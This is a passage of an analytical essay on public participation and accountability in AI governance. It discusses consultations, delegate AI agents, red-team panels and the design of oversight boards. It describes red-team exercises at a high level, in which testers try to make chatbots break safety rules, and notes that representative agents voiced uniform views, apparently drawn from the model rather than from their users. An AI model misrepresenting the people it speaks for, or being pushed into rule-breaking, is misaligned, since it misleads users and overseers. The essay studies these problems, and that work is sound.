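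The other companies' changes are harder to find. Rose describes Meta's work with Stanford as one of the most ambitious programmes of its kind, but doesn't name a product that changed because of it. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of its Global Dialogues. The organisation says they used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It has also turned public input into tests for models. In one exercise, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with more than 70 percent agreement across the groups. Such tests could have a large effect if companies used them before releasing a model. The organisation says its tests influenced safety decisions and release plans in 2025, but doesn't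 identify a release that a company changed or delayed.

### What three governments did with public comments

Governments have much more practice than AI companies at asking for comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations on AI: the United States asked about models that anyone can download and modify, Colombia about a national plan for ethical AI, and Australia about safe and responsible AI.

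| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comments | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Nine weeks in 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Responses per million people, roughly | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| Visible use of comments | A report that mentioned the comments without showing their effect | A final plan with the same structure and content as the draft | A published response and a temporary expert group |

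None of the governments worked very hard to reach ordinary people. The American agency announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the official register, then asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry didn't attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia did more, holding roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Its consultation also overlapped with the report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money from people on welfare, and the scandal may have made Australians more willing to respond.

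Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and added relevant contributions. Staff could have done this in six days because there were only 73 responses, but the ministry didn't identify any changes, so respondents had no way to check its claim.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted the public but that none was responsive. This seems slightly unfair to Australia. Its government answered particular submissions and linked the new expert group to requests for specialised oversight. The group lasted only until September 2024, but neither of the other governments could show a result that could be traced to public input in this way.

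The majority view in the comments was also a poor basis for policy. The 81 anonymous individuals in the American consultation strongly favoured open models, but people who cared less about the subject probably didn't write in. A government can reasonably treat such comments as a source of arguments and give its reasons when it rejects them. According to OECD figures cited by Aaronson and Moreno, only 32 percent of people in the organisation's mostly rich member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

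### AI agents that speak for participants

Response rates are low partly because few people have time to answer 52 questions about AI models after work. Some researchers therefore want AI agents to take part on people's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents do this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. When a discussion opens, the agent can join, write an opinion for her, suggest a statement for the whole group and rank the statements other agents have suggested. The site chooses a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other wins, and the method has a rule for resolving circular results.

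By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had taken part in 140 discussions. Users can ask their agent to interview them about a topic before it joins a discussion, or let it join on its own. Low and colleagues found that opinions were more alike when agents acted on their own. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 after interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about a user didn't make her agent's opinions more distinctive.

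The likely explanation is that the agents' opinions came partly from the language model instead of their users. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and some users may really have agreed. But a discussion among 54 agents may contain far fewer than 54 views.

Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site emails them each week about an action that may have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent also doesn't change what it said in earlier discussions. If it wrongly said in a dozen of them that its user supports facial recognition, she would have to find and correct each statement.

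The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges found them closer to the agents' views than any alternative the researchers tried, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A statement written by a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but matched fewer agents' views. A policymaker given a statement that everyone accepts may still have to make nearly all the decisions herself.

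Anthis, Burke and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, later tested the idea on more people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), they tried three ways of having 746 Americans help divide budgets among AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy by itself.

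Participants liked taking part directly best, rating it 7.6 out of 10, against 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent comes from one questionnaire, and the effect sizes for the other two satisfaction measures imply about 58 percent and 40 percent. All these figures measure how people felt about the process. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but the researchers didn't test whether it argued for what they would have wanted after hearing the discussion. This matters because those who took part directly changed their own preferred budget by 15.4 percentage points on average.

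Some agents also have more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence if its user told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for particular numbers. Agents that spoke later or were built on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. In a real exercise, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore have more say. Some participants noticed that their own agents had lost out, and one complained that "my agent was steamrolled". The organisers could limit the length of messages and vary the speaking order, but it would be harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

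### Whether a person can authorise such an agent

A person can let someone else act for her without approving each step, as when she gives a lawyer power of attorney and doesn't read every letter in advance. In Salkin's terms, a user can authorise her agent by giving it permission, which is much easier to get than permission from the 50 million users a board claims to represent. The permission is strongest when the agent interviews her about one topic, speaks in one discussion and shows her what it said.

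It becomes much weaker when the agent chooses the discussions. A Habermolt user may not know about most of the discussions her agent joins. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agents can consider it, so the site temporarily counts her as having an opinion on a statement that neither she nor her agent has read. She could ratify all this later, but only if she knew what had happened. The 83 users who never revised an opinion may have been satisfied or may never have looked.

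Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies can't share with the public. This is perhaps the most attractive use, because outsiders often know too little to challenge a company. But the user couldn't then find out why her agent agreed to something. A lawyer can see secret evidence that her client can't, but she has professional duties and can lose her licence. An agent faces no similar penalty, so someone independent of the company would have to check how it behaved.

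Another difficulty is conflict of interest. In the study with human participants, the same Google model spoke for the participant and wrote the policy. That is fine for an experiment, but an AI company that used its own model to represent people in a discussion of its rules would be supplying the representative for people whose interests may conflict with its own. Users could bring agents from elsewhere, as Habermolt allows, though in its data those agents' opinions were just as alike.

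Even a perfectly loyal agent has permission only from its own user. The people in the DeepMind study were invented, so they couldn't authorise anyone. A company that filled a discussion with such characters might learn something about the arguments it would face, but it couldn't say that the public had taken part. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort decisions "while creating the appearance of broad participation".

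### Whether participation is decoration

Critics of "participation-washing" could make a strong case from these examples. Colombia barely left itself time to read the comments. OpenAI's policy on erotica seems to have followed its business plans, and nobody has named a Meta product that changed after a forum. Organisers also have an incentive to run these exercises for appearance's sake, because a company can announce that it consulted 1,000 people whether or not it learned anything from them.

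But public input did produce some changes, including Claude's principle on disability rights and Australia's expert group. OpenAI also released its data and disclosed two popular proposals that it hadn't adopted, which suggests it wanted to do more than look obedient to the public. Still, the changes were small and easy for the organisations to accept. OpenAI's new wording on political content, for example, clarified its existing principles without reversing any. The evidence suggests that participants can influence details within limits that the organiser sets.

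Refusing a popular proposal doesn't prove that an exercise was only for show. OpenAI had a good reason to restrict tailored political content. A participant who ranks four answers can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. And if the company had adopted everything its participants wanted, 1,000 people whom other users never chose would have made rules for all users.

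A more revealing test is whether the answers could have changed the decision. An organiser can let others check this by publishing a draft of the rule before it asks anyone, along with the parts that are still open and the result that would lead it to change them. Anthropic's researchers also took a step that few organisers take. They trained a second model on the company's own constitution, so anyone could see what difference the public's version made.

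Organisers can also show participants the finished rule. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant. It could have asked many of them, because 685 returned for the follow-up study to rank more answers.

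## Whether red-team panels stand in for the people at risk

Members of a red-team panel try to make an AI system behave badly so that the developer can correct the fault before it hurts someone. Their task differs from that of people who rank chatbot answers for a company, who say how they would like a system to behave. Organisers increasingly recruit panellists from the groups that a fault would hurt, which raises the question of whether those panellists represent anyone.

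### What a panel does

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-team exercise at Google DeepMind with 313 participants. 225 tried to make a chatbot misbehave and 286 rated the resulting conversations, so most did both. The researchers tried to recruit evenly across gender and ethnicity, but found too few non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

Each tester received a randomly generated assignment. It specified a rule from a company safety policy that the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and what kind of ordinary use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also included a group to target. The testers produced 8,360 conversations.

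Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their ratings. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, analysed the results and wrote the report. Participants could say that a conversation broke a rule, but the people who wrote the policy had already decided the rules.

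### Finding faults and speaking for a group

An organiser can claim that its panellists are good at finding faults, which others can check by repeating the tests. It can also claim that they speak for the people those faults would hurt, and only this is a claim to represent anyone. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as an example of companies opening up "a little". Such a panel has hardly any claim to represent the public, though it has a good claim to be skilled at finding faults.

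The organisers of a 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, wanted testers to bring more than technical skill. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models on 21 topics. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) says democratic governance should centre "the people on whom technology will ultimately be used".

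About a tenth of the participants, 220 people from 18 states, were community-college students and others from organisations usually left out at first when new technology arrives, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. This made the crowd more varied than most companies' own teams. But most participants were there because they were attending a hacking conference, and the winners received a graphics processor. The 2024 successor was a test of skill, since it asked for flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model should do, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

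Singapore's government paid more attention to who its testers were. In November 2024 its digital agency, IMDA, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) says trained annotators accepted 1,335 of their 2,209 submissions as real examples of bias. In an online round, 308 people from seven countries produced another 1,887. About 69 percent of the examples from the first round were in regional languages. The testers' fluency partly explains this, but an English-only panel would have missed all of those regional-language examples.

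Before testing, the experts named the three most important kinds of bias in their own countries. This was the closest they came to acting as representatives, because they were deciding what their compatriots should worry about. Five of the nine lists included gender, and the Indian experts added caste. No list included disability or sexual orientation, although both were among the categories. The experts may have thought these important but had no room for them among the three. A disabled woman in Hanoi or Jakarta might have picked different biases, and she had no say in who the experts were. Japan's six participants came from two universities, two research institutes and an association for deep learning, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

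IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a successor with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. The successor tested whether AI applications leak data. That is a more factual question than whether a joke about a region is offensive, so it matters less whom the testers represent.

*DisaBench* (2026), a framework for testing how language models harm disabled people, gave the people affected more control over the categories of harm. Its developers held five workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities. They kept a category only if it appeared in models' outputs and was meaningful to the community concerned. One category covers models that give worse answers once a user mentions a disability, a fault that a tester who never mentions one wouldn't find.

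### Whether background changes the results

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people are better than outsiders at exposing prejudice against their own group. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders, and found no significant difference in how often the attacks succeeded.

Raters' backgrounds affected their ratings. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of the relevant conversations, and outsiders said so in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A company that recruits minority testers to provoke a model but leaves the rating to its usual staff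 may therefore lose much of what those testers could contribute.

An older Google project shows that a diverse crowd isn't always more sensitive to unsafe content than a company's experts. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity, to rate 350 conversations with a chatbot. They removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. The majority disagreed with the in-house safety expert on 34 percent of conversations, including 30 percent of all conversations where the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

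*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to AI-generated images, with 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. The probability that a Black rater found an image more harmful than a White rater did was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

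Larger differences can appear on particular subjects. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that the odds of a Black annotator calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator. If a White annotator had a 20 percent chance of flagging a tweet, a Black annotator would have about a 58 percent chance. But annotators from Africa were much less likely than others to flag tweets, so a company that hired a tester in Lagos to speak for Black women in Chicago could easily misjudge what those women would find sexist. Still, differences between the tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation in labels.

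More recent work suggests that one person's rating is a poor guide to what their group thinks. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people's ratings of the same text differed in three datasets, including DICES. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7 percent. Two raters agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

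*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed two datasets of offensive and hateful language in full and found that no rater trait had a clear effect on its own. Traits sometimes mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for instance, hateful words influenced older raters more than younger ones.

Real differences between groups can be hard to see in individuals. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging over many people partly cancels out personal quirks but preserves a shared difference. Suppose half of a group would flag an output and 41 percent of outsiders would. One panellist from the group can only say yes or no, and either answer is nearly as likely from an outsider. Even 25 panellists from the group would give only a rough estimate. A panel with one member from each of 30 groups therefore looks representative but reveals little about what any of those groups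 thinks.

### How a majority vote can erase a minority's judgement

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's joke, and only one belongs to the group it mocks. She calls it harmful and the other nine call it harmless. A majority vote records no harm. If she rates it 5 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful) and the others rate it 1, the average is 1.4, which also looks safe. She may have recognised an insult that the others didn't know, or she may be unusually sensitive. If the organiser reports only one number, readers can't investigate which it was.

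Rastogi and colleagues simulated the effect of averaging by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else. When the group was Black, Latino or South Asian raters, between 24 and 28 images, or about 5 or 6 percent of the 450 in the bias category, were likely to fail for bias under the group's average but pass under everyone else's. The verdict on most images did not depend on who rated them.

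An organiser can instead use one of several rules that give the targeted group's ratings separate weight. In an invented example, 70 percent of the group would call output A harmful and 20 percent would call output B harmful, while 10 percent of outsiders would object to either. If everyone rates independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance of recording harm in A | Chance of recording harm in B |
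|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten raters, one from the group | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| One group member decides | 70% | 20% |
| Any one of five group members can flag it | Over 99% | 67% |
| Majority of five group members decides | 84% | 6% |

An ordinary majority vote almost never marks A as harmful, though most of the targeted group would object to it. Letting any of five members flag an output catches nearly everything but raises many false alarms, so it suits a first search for outputs to review. A majority of the five is better for a final verdict. A panel looking for harm needs a rule that allows one group's objection to be enough, unlike public-input exercises, which often look for statements that every group can accept.

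Weidinger and colleagues went further and normally let only members of the targeted group rate hate speech and stereotypes, including as the third rater. They argue that affected communities give "a more legitimate signal" about offence against themselves. This treats the raters as representatives of their group, which is reasonable for insults aimed at one group. It works less well when an output affects two groups in opposite ways, such as a satire of religious teaching on homosexuality. Believers might call it hateful, while gay readers might think suppressing it would be worse. Someone then has to decide whose rating gets the extra weight.

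### Pay, secrecy and distress

Asking people to test for prejudice against themselves can hurt them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often treat as inferior. Each tried for up to 45 minutes to draw this prejudice out of a chatbot. Their distress rose by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the changes, which psychologists count as a large effect. Their sense of their group's worth also fell, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support.

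Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and several were proud of helping to protect others. They also believed that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions. Kim and colleagues had no outsiders for comparison, and the attack results from Google DeepMind are a reason to doubt this belief. The researchers sensibly turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, but such screening may exclude some of the people a prejudice has hurt most. An organiser that wants their views has to find a gentler way to ask.

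The participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, roughly $15 to $19 an hour. Gillespie and colleagues report that companies have compensated outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or credits for using their models. They also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment for testers and exercises that help them step out of a hostile role after a session. *Organization Matters* (2025) points out that marginalised workers already do much of this work without recognition.

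Confidentiality agreements make it even harder for a panellist to represent anyone. Gillespie and colleagues note that these agreements can prevent employees from raising concerns publicly. An outside panellist who signs one may be unable to consult her community before a test or tell it what she found. Salkin expects informal representatives to consult the people they speak for and be open with them, so a panellist under these restrictions would have to break either her contract or her duties to the group.

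Even without such an agreement, a panellist normally gives her results to the organiser and has no duty to report to anyone else. She may not have much to report, because it is unclear how many of the faults that red teams find are fixed, as Gillespie and colleagues observe. After the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, the organisers released the conversations without saying which company's model had produced each one, so a community that found itself insulted in the data wouldn't know which company to complain to.

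### Panellists as witnesses

These difficulties are a reason to treat panellists as witnesses. A witness doesn't need to be elected, because she only reports what she saw and others judge whether she is accurate. Suppose a carer on a panel gives the hiring tool two CVs that are identical except for a year's gap, and the tool scores the one with the gap lower. The penalty is real even if no other carer has heard of her. Treating her as a witness also means she doesn't have to speak for millions of carers, which the evidence on raters suggests she couldn't do reliably.

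But the carer can't agree, on behalf of other carers, that a smaller penalty would be fair. Her silence doesn't prove much either. If three carers test the tool and find nothing, the software firm can truthfully report only that. It would need to ask many more carers before saying that carers in general think the tool is fair, and it would need their permission before saying that they had consented to it. Audiences can easily miss this distinction, for example when a company presents six nurses' error reports as the approval of "clinicians". A careful report would include the number of panellists from each group, how the organiser chose them, and the dissenting ratings beside the verdict.

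Some red-team panels go beyond giving evidence and judge which harms matter most. The experts in Singapore did something like this when they ranked their countries' biases, and so does any panel that decides how much harm is tolerable. For these judgments, the people affected need a say in who sits on the panel or a chance to change its list of harms, as participants in the *DisaBench* workshops had.

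Panel members must also be free to say what they found. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since published instructions for making a model misbehave would help people who want to misuse it. A confidentiality agreement could protect those details and still let the carer tell other carers that she found a penalty for career gaps, when she reported it, and whether the firm has removed it.

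## How a body is kept independent and held to account

A carer on a firm's panel who is allowed to tell other carers what she found has some independence from the firm that recruited her. But those carers still can't make her explain what she left out, or stop the firm from inviting her again. A standing oversight board can also be unaccountable to the people it represents, however well its founders protect it from the company.

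A body is independent of a company if the company can't steer it by threatening its money, its members' positions or its access to information. Accountability is separate, and requires that affected people can question and penalise the body. Suppose the companion chatbot's maker puts enough money in a trust to fund its oversight board permanently, gives up all say over appointments, and lets members serve until they retire and choose their own successors. The company would then have very little influence over the board, but so would the 50 million users. If the members grew lazy, or read only the complaints written in English, nobody outside the board could do much about it.

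If users elected a board every year but the company paid it month by month, the board would have the opposite weakness. Users could vote out idle members, but members might hesitate to order the company to do anything expensive.

### Good selection and the threat of punishment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jane Mansbridge's two models of how people get a representative to serve them. In the sanctions model, people assume that their representative's interests conflict with their own, so they watch her closely, reward good behaviour and punish bad. In the selection model, they look for someone who already wants what they want, for her own reasons. Selection takes more effort at the start but needs less supervision later. Mansbridge thinks real arrangements always mix the two, and she recommends relying mainly on selection and keeping sanctions in reserve.

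A well-selected representative still has to account for what she does. Mansbridge uses the term narrative accountability for cases where the representative explains her reasons and the people she represents only listen. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions, partly to find out whether they still want the same things.

The selection model assumes that people choose their own representatives. It seems to suit oversight boards in one respect, because someone who has spent thirty years defending free expression will probably go on defending it without a threat of dismissal. But if a company chooses members who share its outlook, or sitting members choose people like themselves, the new members' aims will match those of whoever chose them. Users have no assurance that these members share their aims, so they need sanctions more than people who chose their own representative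 do.

Published rulings give narrative accountability to anyone who reads them. The chatbot's board could add deliberative accountability at little expense by holding a hearing twice a year, where members would answer questions from users whose complaints they had rejected and from groups that speak for third parties.

A body can also suffer when it doesn't explain its decisions. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned within days, after which most of the board resigned. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor argue that the board never gave the people involved clear and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary. A better explanation might not have saved the board, since staff and investors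 could still have seriously damaged the company. The board's legal duty was to a public mission, but the public had no comparable way to support or oppose the board.

### Seven ways of holding power to account

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a right to hold someone to a set of standards, judge whether she has met them, and impose a sanction if she hasn't. Both sides have to recognise the standards and the right to apply them. Accountability works after the fact, though people may behave better because they expect it. In the United States, impeachment is a form of accountability because it punishes past conduct, whereas the president's veto is a check because it can stop a bill from becoming law.

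Theorists disagree about who should have this right. In what Grant and Keohane call the participation model, it belongs to the people a decision affects, while in the delegation model it belongs to whoever entrusted the decision-maker with power. The two models explain why World Bank officials and their critics often talked past each other. The officials pointed out that they answered to their superiors and ultimately to governments, and asked whom the campaigning charities answered to. The campaigners replied that the Bank didn't answer to the poor people affected by its projects.

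No world electorate exists to settle such arguments, so Grant and Keohane looked for mechanisms that already constrain powerful organisations, and found seven. The table applies them to the companion chatbot's board.

| Mechanism | Who uses it | How it might work on the chatbot's board | Can affected people use it themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organisation | The chair disciplines the board's staff | No |
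| Supervisory | One organisation over another | Trustees replace a member who neglects her work | No |
| Fiscal | Funders | The company refuses to renew the money | No |
| Legal | Courts | A court enforces the trust's terms or a statute | Only if the law lets them bring a case |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Users leave the chatbot, and the company blames the board | Users can, but most third parties can't |
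| Peer | Similar organisations | Other boards and charities stop cooperating | Only through an organisation |
| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Bad publicity damages the members' standing | Yes, if enough people pay attention |

Affected people can therefore use market and reputational pressure themselves, and sometimes the courts. Market pressure is a clumsy way to discipline a board. A user who leaves because the board ignored her complaint looks the same in the company's figures as one who lost interest. Her leaving also punishes the company, which may respond by weakening the board. A job applicant whom the hiring tool rejects isn't the software firm's customer, though she could stop shopping at the supermarket.

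Reputational pressure has worked against large companies. Activists criticised Nike in the 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, although it had not necessarily broken any law. But reputation depends on what people believe, which can be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil rig Shell wanted to sink contained 5,000 tons of oil. After a campaign that badly hurt Shell's reputation, Greenpeace admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. An oversight board could suffer equally unfair criticism, and members who fear it may avoid unpopular rulings.

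An institution can be heavily accountable to the wrong people. Grant and Keohane think the World Bank is highly constrained, but mainly by powerful states. Dovi, in *Accountability as Resistance*, gives the example of American food aid to Haiti. Many rules governed how officials spent the money, but they gave American political and economic interests, including those of shipping firms, more weight than the interests of Haitians. Bill Clinton later apologised for policies that had ruined Haiti's rice farming. More audits of the same kind would not have helped the farmers. Similarly, a company can publish its board's accounts, review the board's performance every year and call this strong accountability, even if the board reports only to the company.

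### When others impose the penalty

Jennifer Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007) starts from the problem that some people are too poor, ill or easily replaced to punish a powerful organisation. If accountability requires sanctions, these people can't hold the organisation to account, and the inequality is unlikely to disappear soon. Rubenstein proposes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts in place of the weaker people.

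In *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space*, Dania (2021) explains that a surrogate, acting for the people affected, can step in to agree the standards, find out whether the organisation has met them, or impose the penalty. For example, in 1997 campaigners gathered evidence about garment factories in Nicaragua, and an American television programme showed the conditions there. Several large companies, including Nike and Reebok, admitted responsibility. The workers could hardly have achieved this alone, because most were desperately poor and an employer could easily have replaced anyone who complained.

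An oversight board is a surrogate for the people affected. It asks the company for information that users can't get, applies rules that users did not write and, if its rulings are binding, makes the company change its conduct. Rubenstein judges a surrogate by how closely it does what the affected people would have done for themselves, including whether it looked for the information they would have wanted and imposed the penalty they would have chosen. A board could fail this test even if it applied its own published standards correctly.

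A surrogate may impose a penalty that the affected person doesn't want. Dovi recounts a case that Rubenstein took from investigations of aid workers in West Africa who had sex with refugees in exchange for food. One woman refused to name the worker involved because he would lose his job, leaving her unable to feed herself and her child. Rubenstein concludes that a charity that fired him could not easily call this accountability to the woman, since she rejected the standard it applied. The charity could still have excellent reasons to fire him, including the safety of other women. But it would owe her another source of food, and Dovi argues that institutions should create better choices for the people they help as well as punish wrongdoers.

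This problem also arises outside emergencies. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines international labour rights schemes, most of which let consumers and activists hold decision-makers to account on workers' behalf. In some cases, the workers these schemes are meant to help do not seem to welcome the resulting policies. A board overseeing the hiring tool could make a similar mistake. Suppose it bans the tool because it penalises career gaps, and the agency goes back to having tired staff skim 5,000 applications. Some carers might have preferred to keep the software and remove the penalty.

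The other risk is that nobody can punish the surrogate. Charities can shame the World Bank for failing to compensate Chinese farmers, but the farmers can't do anything to the charities. Adding a second surrogate to watch the first doesn't solve this, because nobody can punish the second one either. For reasons like these, Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability is usually worse than the standard kind. Dania therefore thinks surrogates should use their position to help affected people gain power, so that eventually they need no surrogate. For a board, this could mean paying for a carers' association to hire its own technical adviser, even though the adviser might then criticise the board.

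### Money and tenure

A board can't be a dependable surrogate for affected people if its funding can be cut off, so its designers usually start with funding. Carozza, a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, explains in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta's 2026 contribution goes into an irrevocable trust and secures the Board's work through 2028. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it doesn't have to contribute more. The Board's independence is therefore strongest just after a payment and weakens as the money runs down, when members know that the company they are judging will soon decide whether they continue. Carozza ends the announcement by acknowledging Meta's leadership in supporting the Board. This is ordinary courtesy towards a funder and isn't evidence that a ruling has ever changed, but it reflects a financial dependence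 that a court doesn't have on the defendants it judges.

A permanent endowment would solve this problem, but it would be expensive. If the chatbot's board costs $5 million a year, three years of funding costs $15 million. The trust would need $125 million to pay the same amount forever from investments that earn 4 percent above inflation. Companies understandably prefer the smaller sum, which also leaves them more influence.

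Several companies could share the cost of an oversight body. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino said that if the Oversight Board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder. The Board had tried to interest other platforms and got "one door slammed in our face after another". The platforms worried about confidentiality and didn't want to join a body seen as Meta's. They also had no need to pay, because they could read the Board's published opinions for free. A board that kept its reasoning secret might find it easier to sell memberships, but it would be much less accountable to the public. A law requiring every large AI company to contribute would let a board publish its reasoning without having to persuade companies to pay. If five companies paid equal shares, the board would lose only a fifth of its income when one left, though all five might still dislike the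 same rulings.

Members also need protection from dismissal. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Cohen and Suzor suggest borrowing from fields where the law requires companies to have certain officers, or where shareholders rather than executives appoint the auditors. Staggered terms also slow down anyone trying to take over a body through appointments. Suppose the fifteen members of the chatbot's oversight body serve three years each and five leave every year. Someone who gained control of appointments would have five allies after the first round and wouldn't have a majority until after the second.

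These protections also limit users. If members can lose their seats only for serious misconduct, users can't replace them for being slow, timid or out of touch. A single non-renewable term gives a member the most independence because she has no reappointment to hope for, but it also means no one can refuse to reappoint her, which is one of the few sanctions anyone could reasonably apply.

### Information that others cannot see

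Even a well-funded board whose members have secure positions depends on what the company shows it. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Auditors in more established industries routinely examine information that companies don't publish, and this case shows why AI evaluators want the same access.

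Such access requires the public to trust the evaluator. Readers can examine METR's reasoning but not the withheld examples, so they can't tell whether another evaluator would have interpreted those examples differently. METR acted as a surrogate at the information stage, and people affected by Anthropic's models had no part in choosing it or deciding what it should look for.

A second evaluator with the same access would help, particularly if the company didn't choose both. A board could also publish a list of what it asked for and what the company refused, with a general reason for each refusal. The chatbot's users could then see, for example, that the company had withheld its figures on conversations about self-harm.

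Companies can also cut off access later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes addressing this with a single agreement that covers both multiyear funding and access to models, including those a company uses internally but hasn't released. This would make it harder for a company to reduce an evaluator's access over time while still funding it and taking credit for doing so.

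### Binding rulings and the duty to respond

A body's influence depends on what the company does with its conclusions. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that when he was interviewed for the Board, he kept asking whether its decisions were binding, because he didn't want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". He now puts more weight on the Board's non-binding recommendations, because Meta must respond to them, which forces it into a dialogue.

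The Board says Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of its recommendations in whole or in part. Meta says in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The report highlights particular changes but gives no overall adoption rate. Meta can fulfill its duty to respond by refusing a recommendation, so the number of responses doesn't show how many recommendations it adopted.

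If the Board's 75 percent applies to all 326 recommendations, Meta adopted about 245 at least partly and turned down about 81. That is a high rate for advice that a company is free to ignore. But "in whole or in part" could cover very different records. The Board has been much more persuasive if Meta fully adopted 200 of the 245 than if it fully adopted 80 and took a sentence or two from each of the others.

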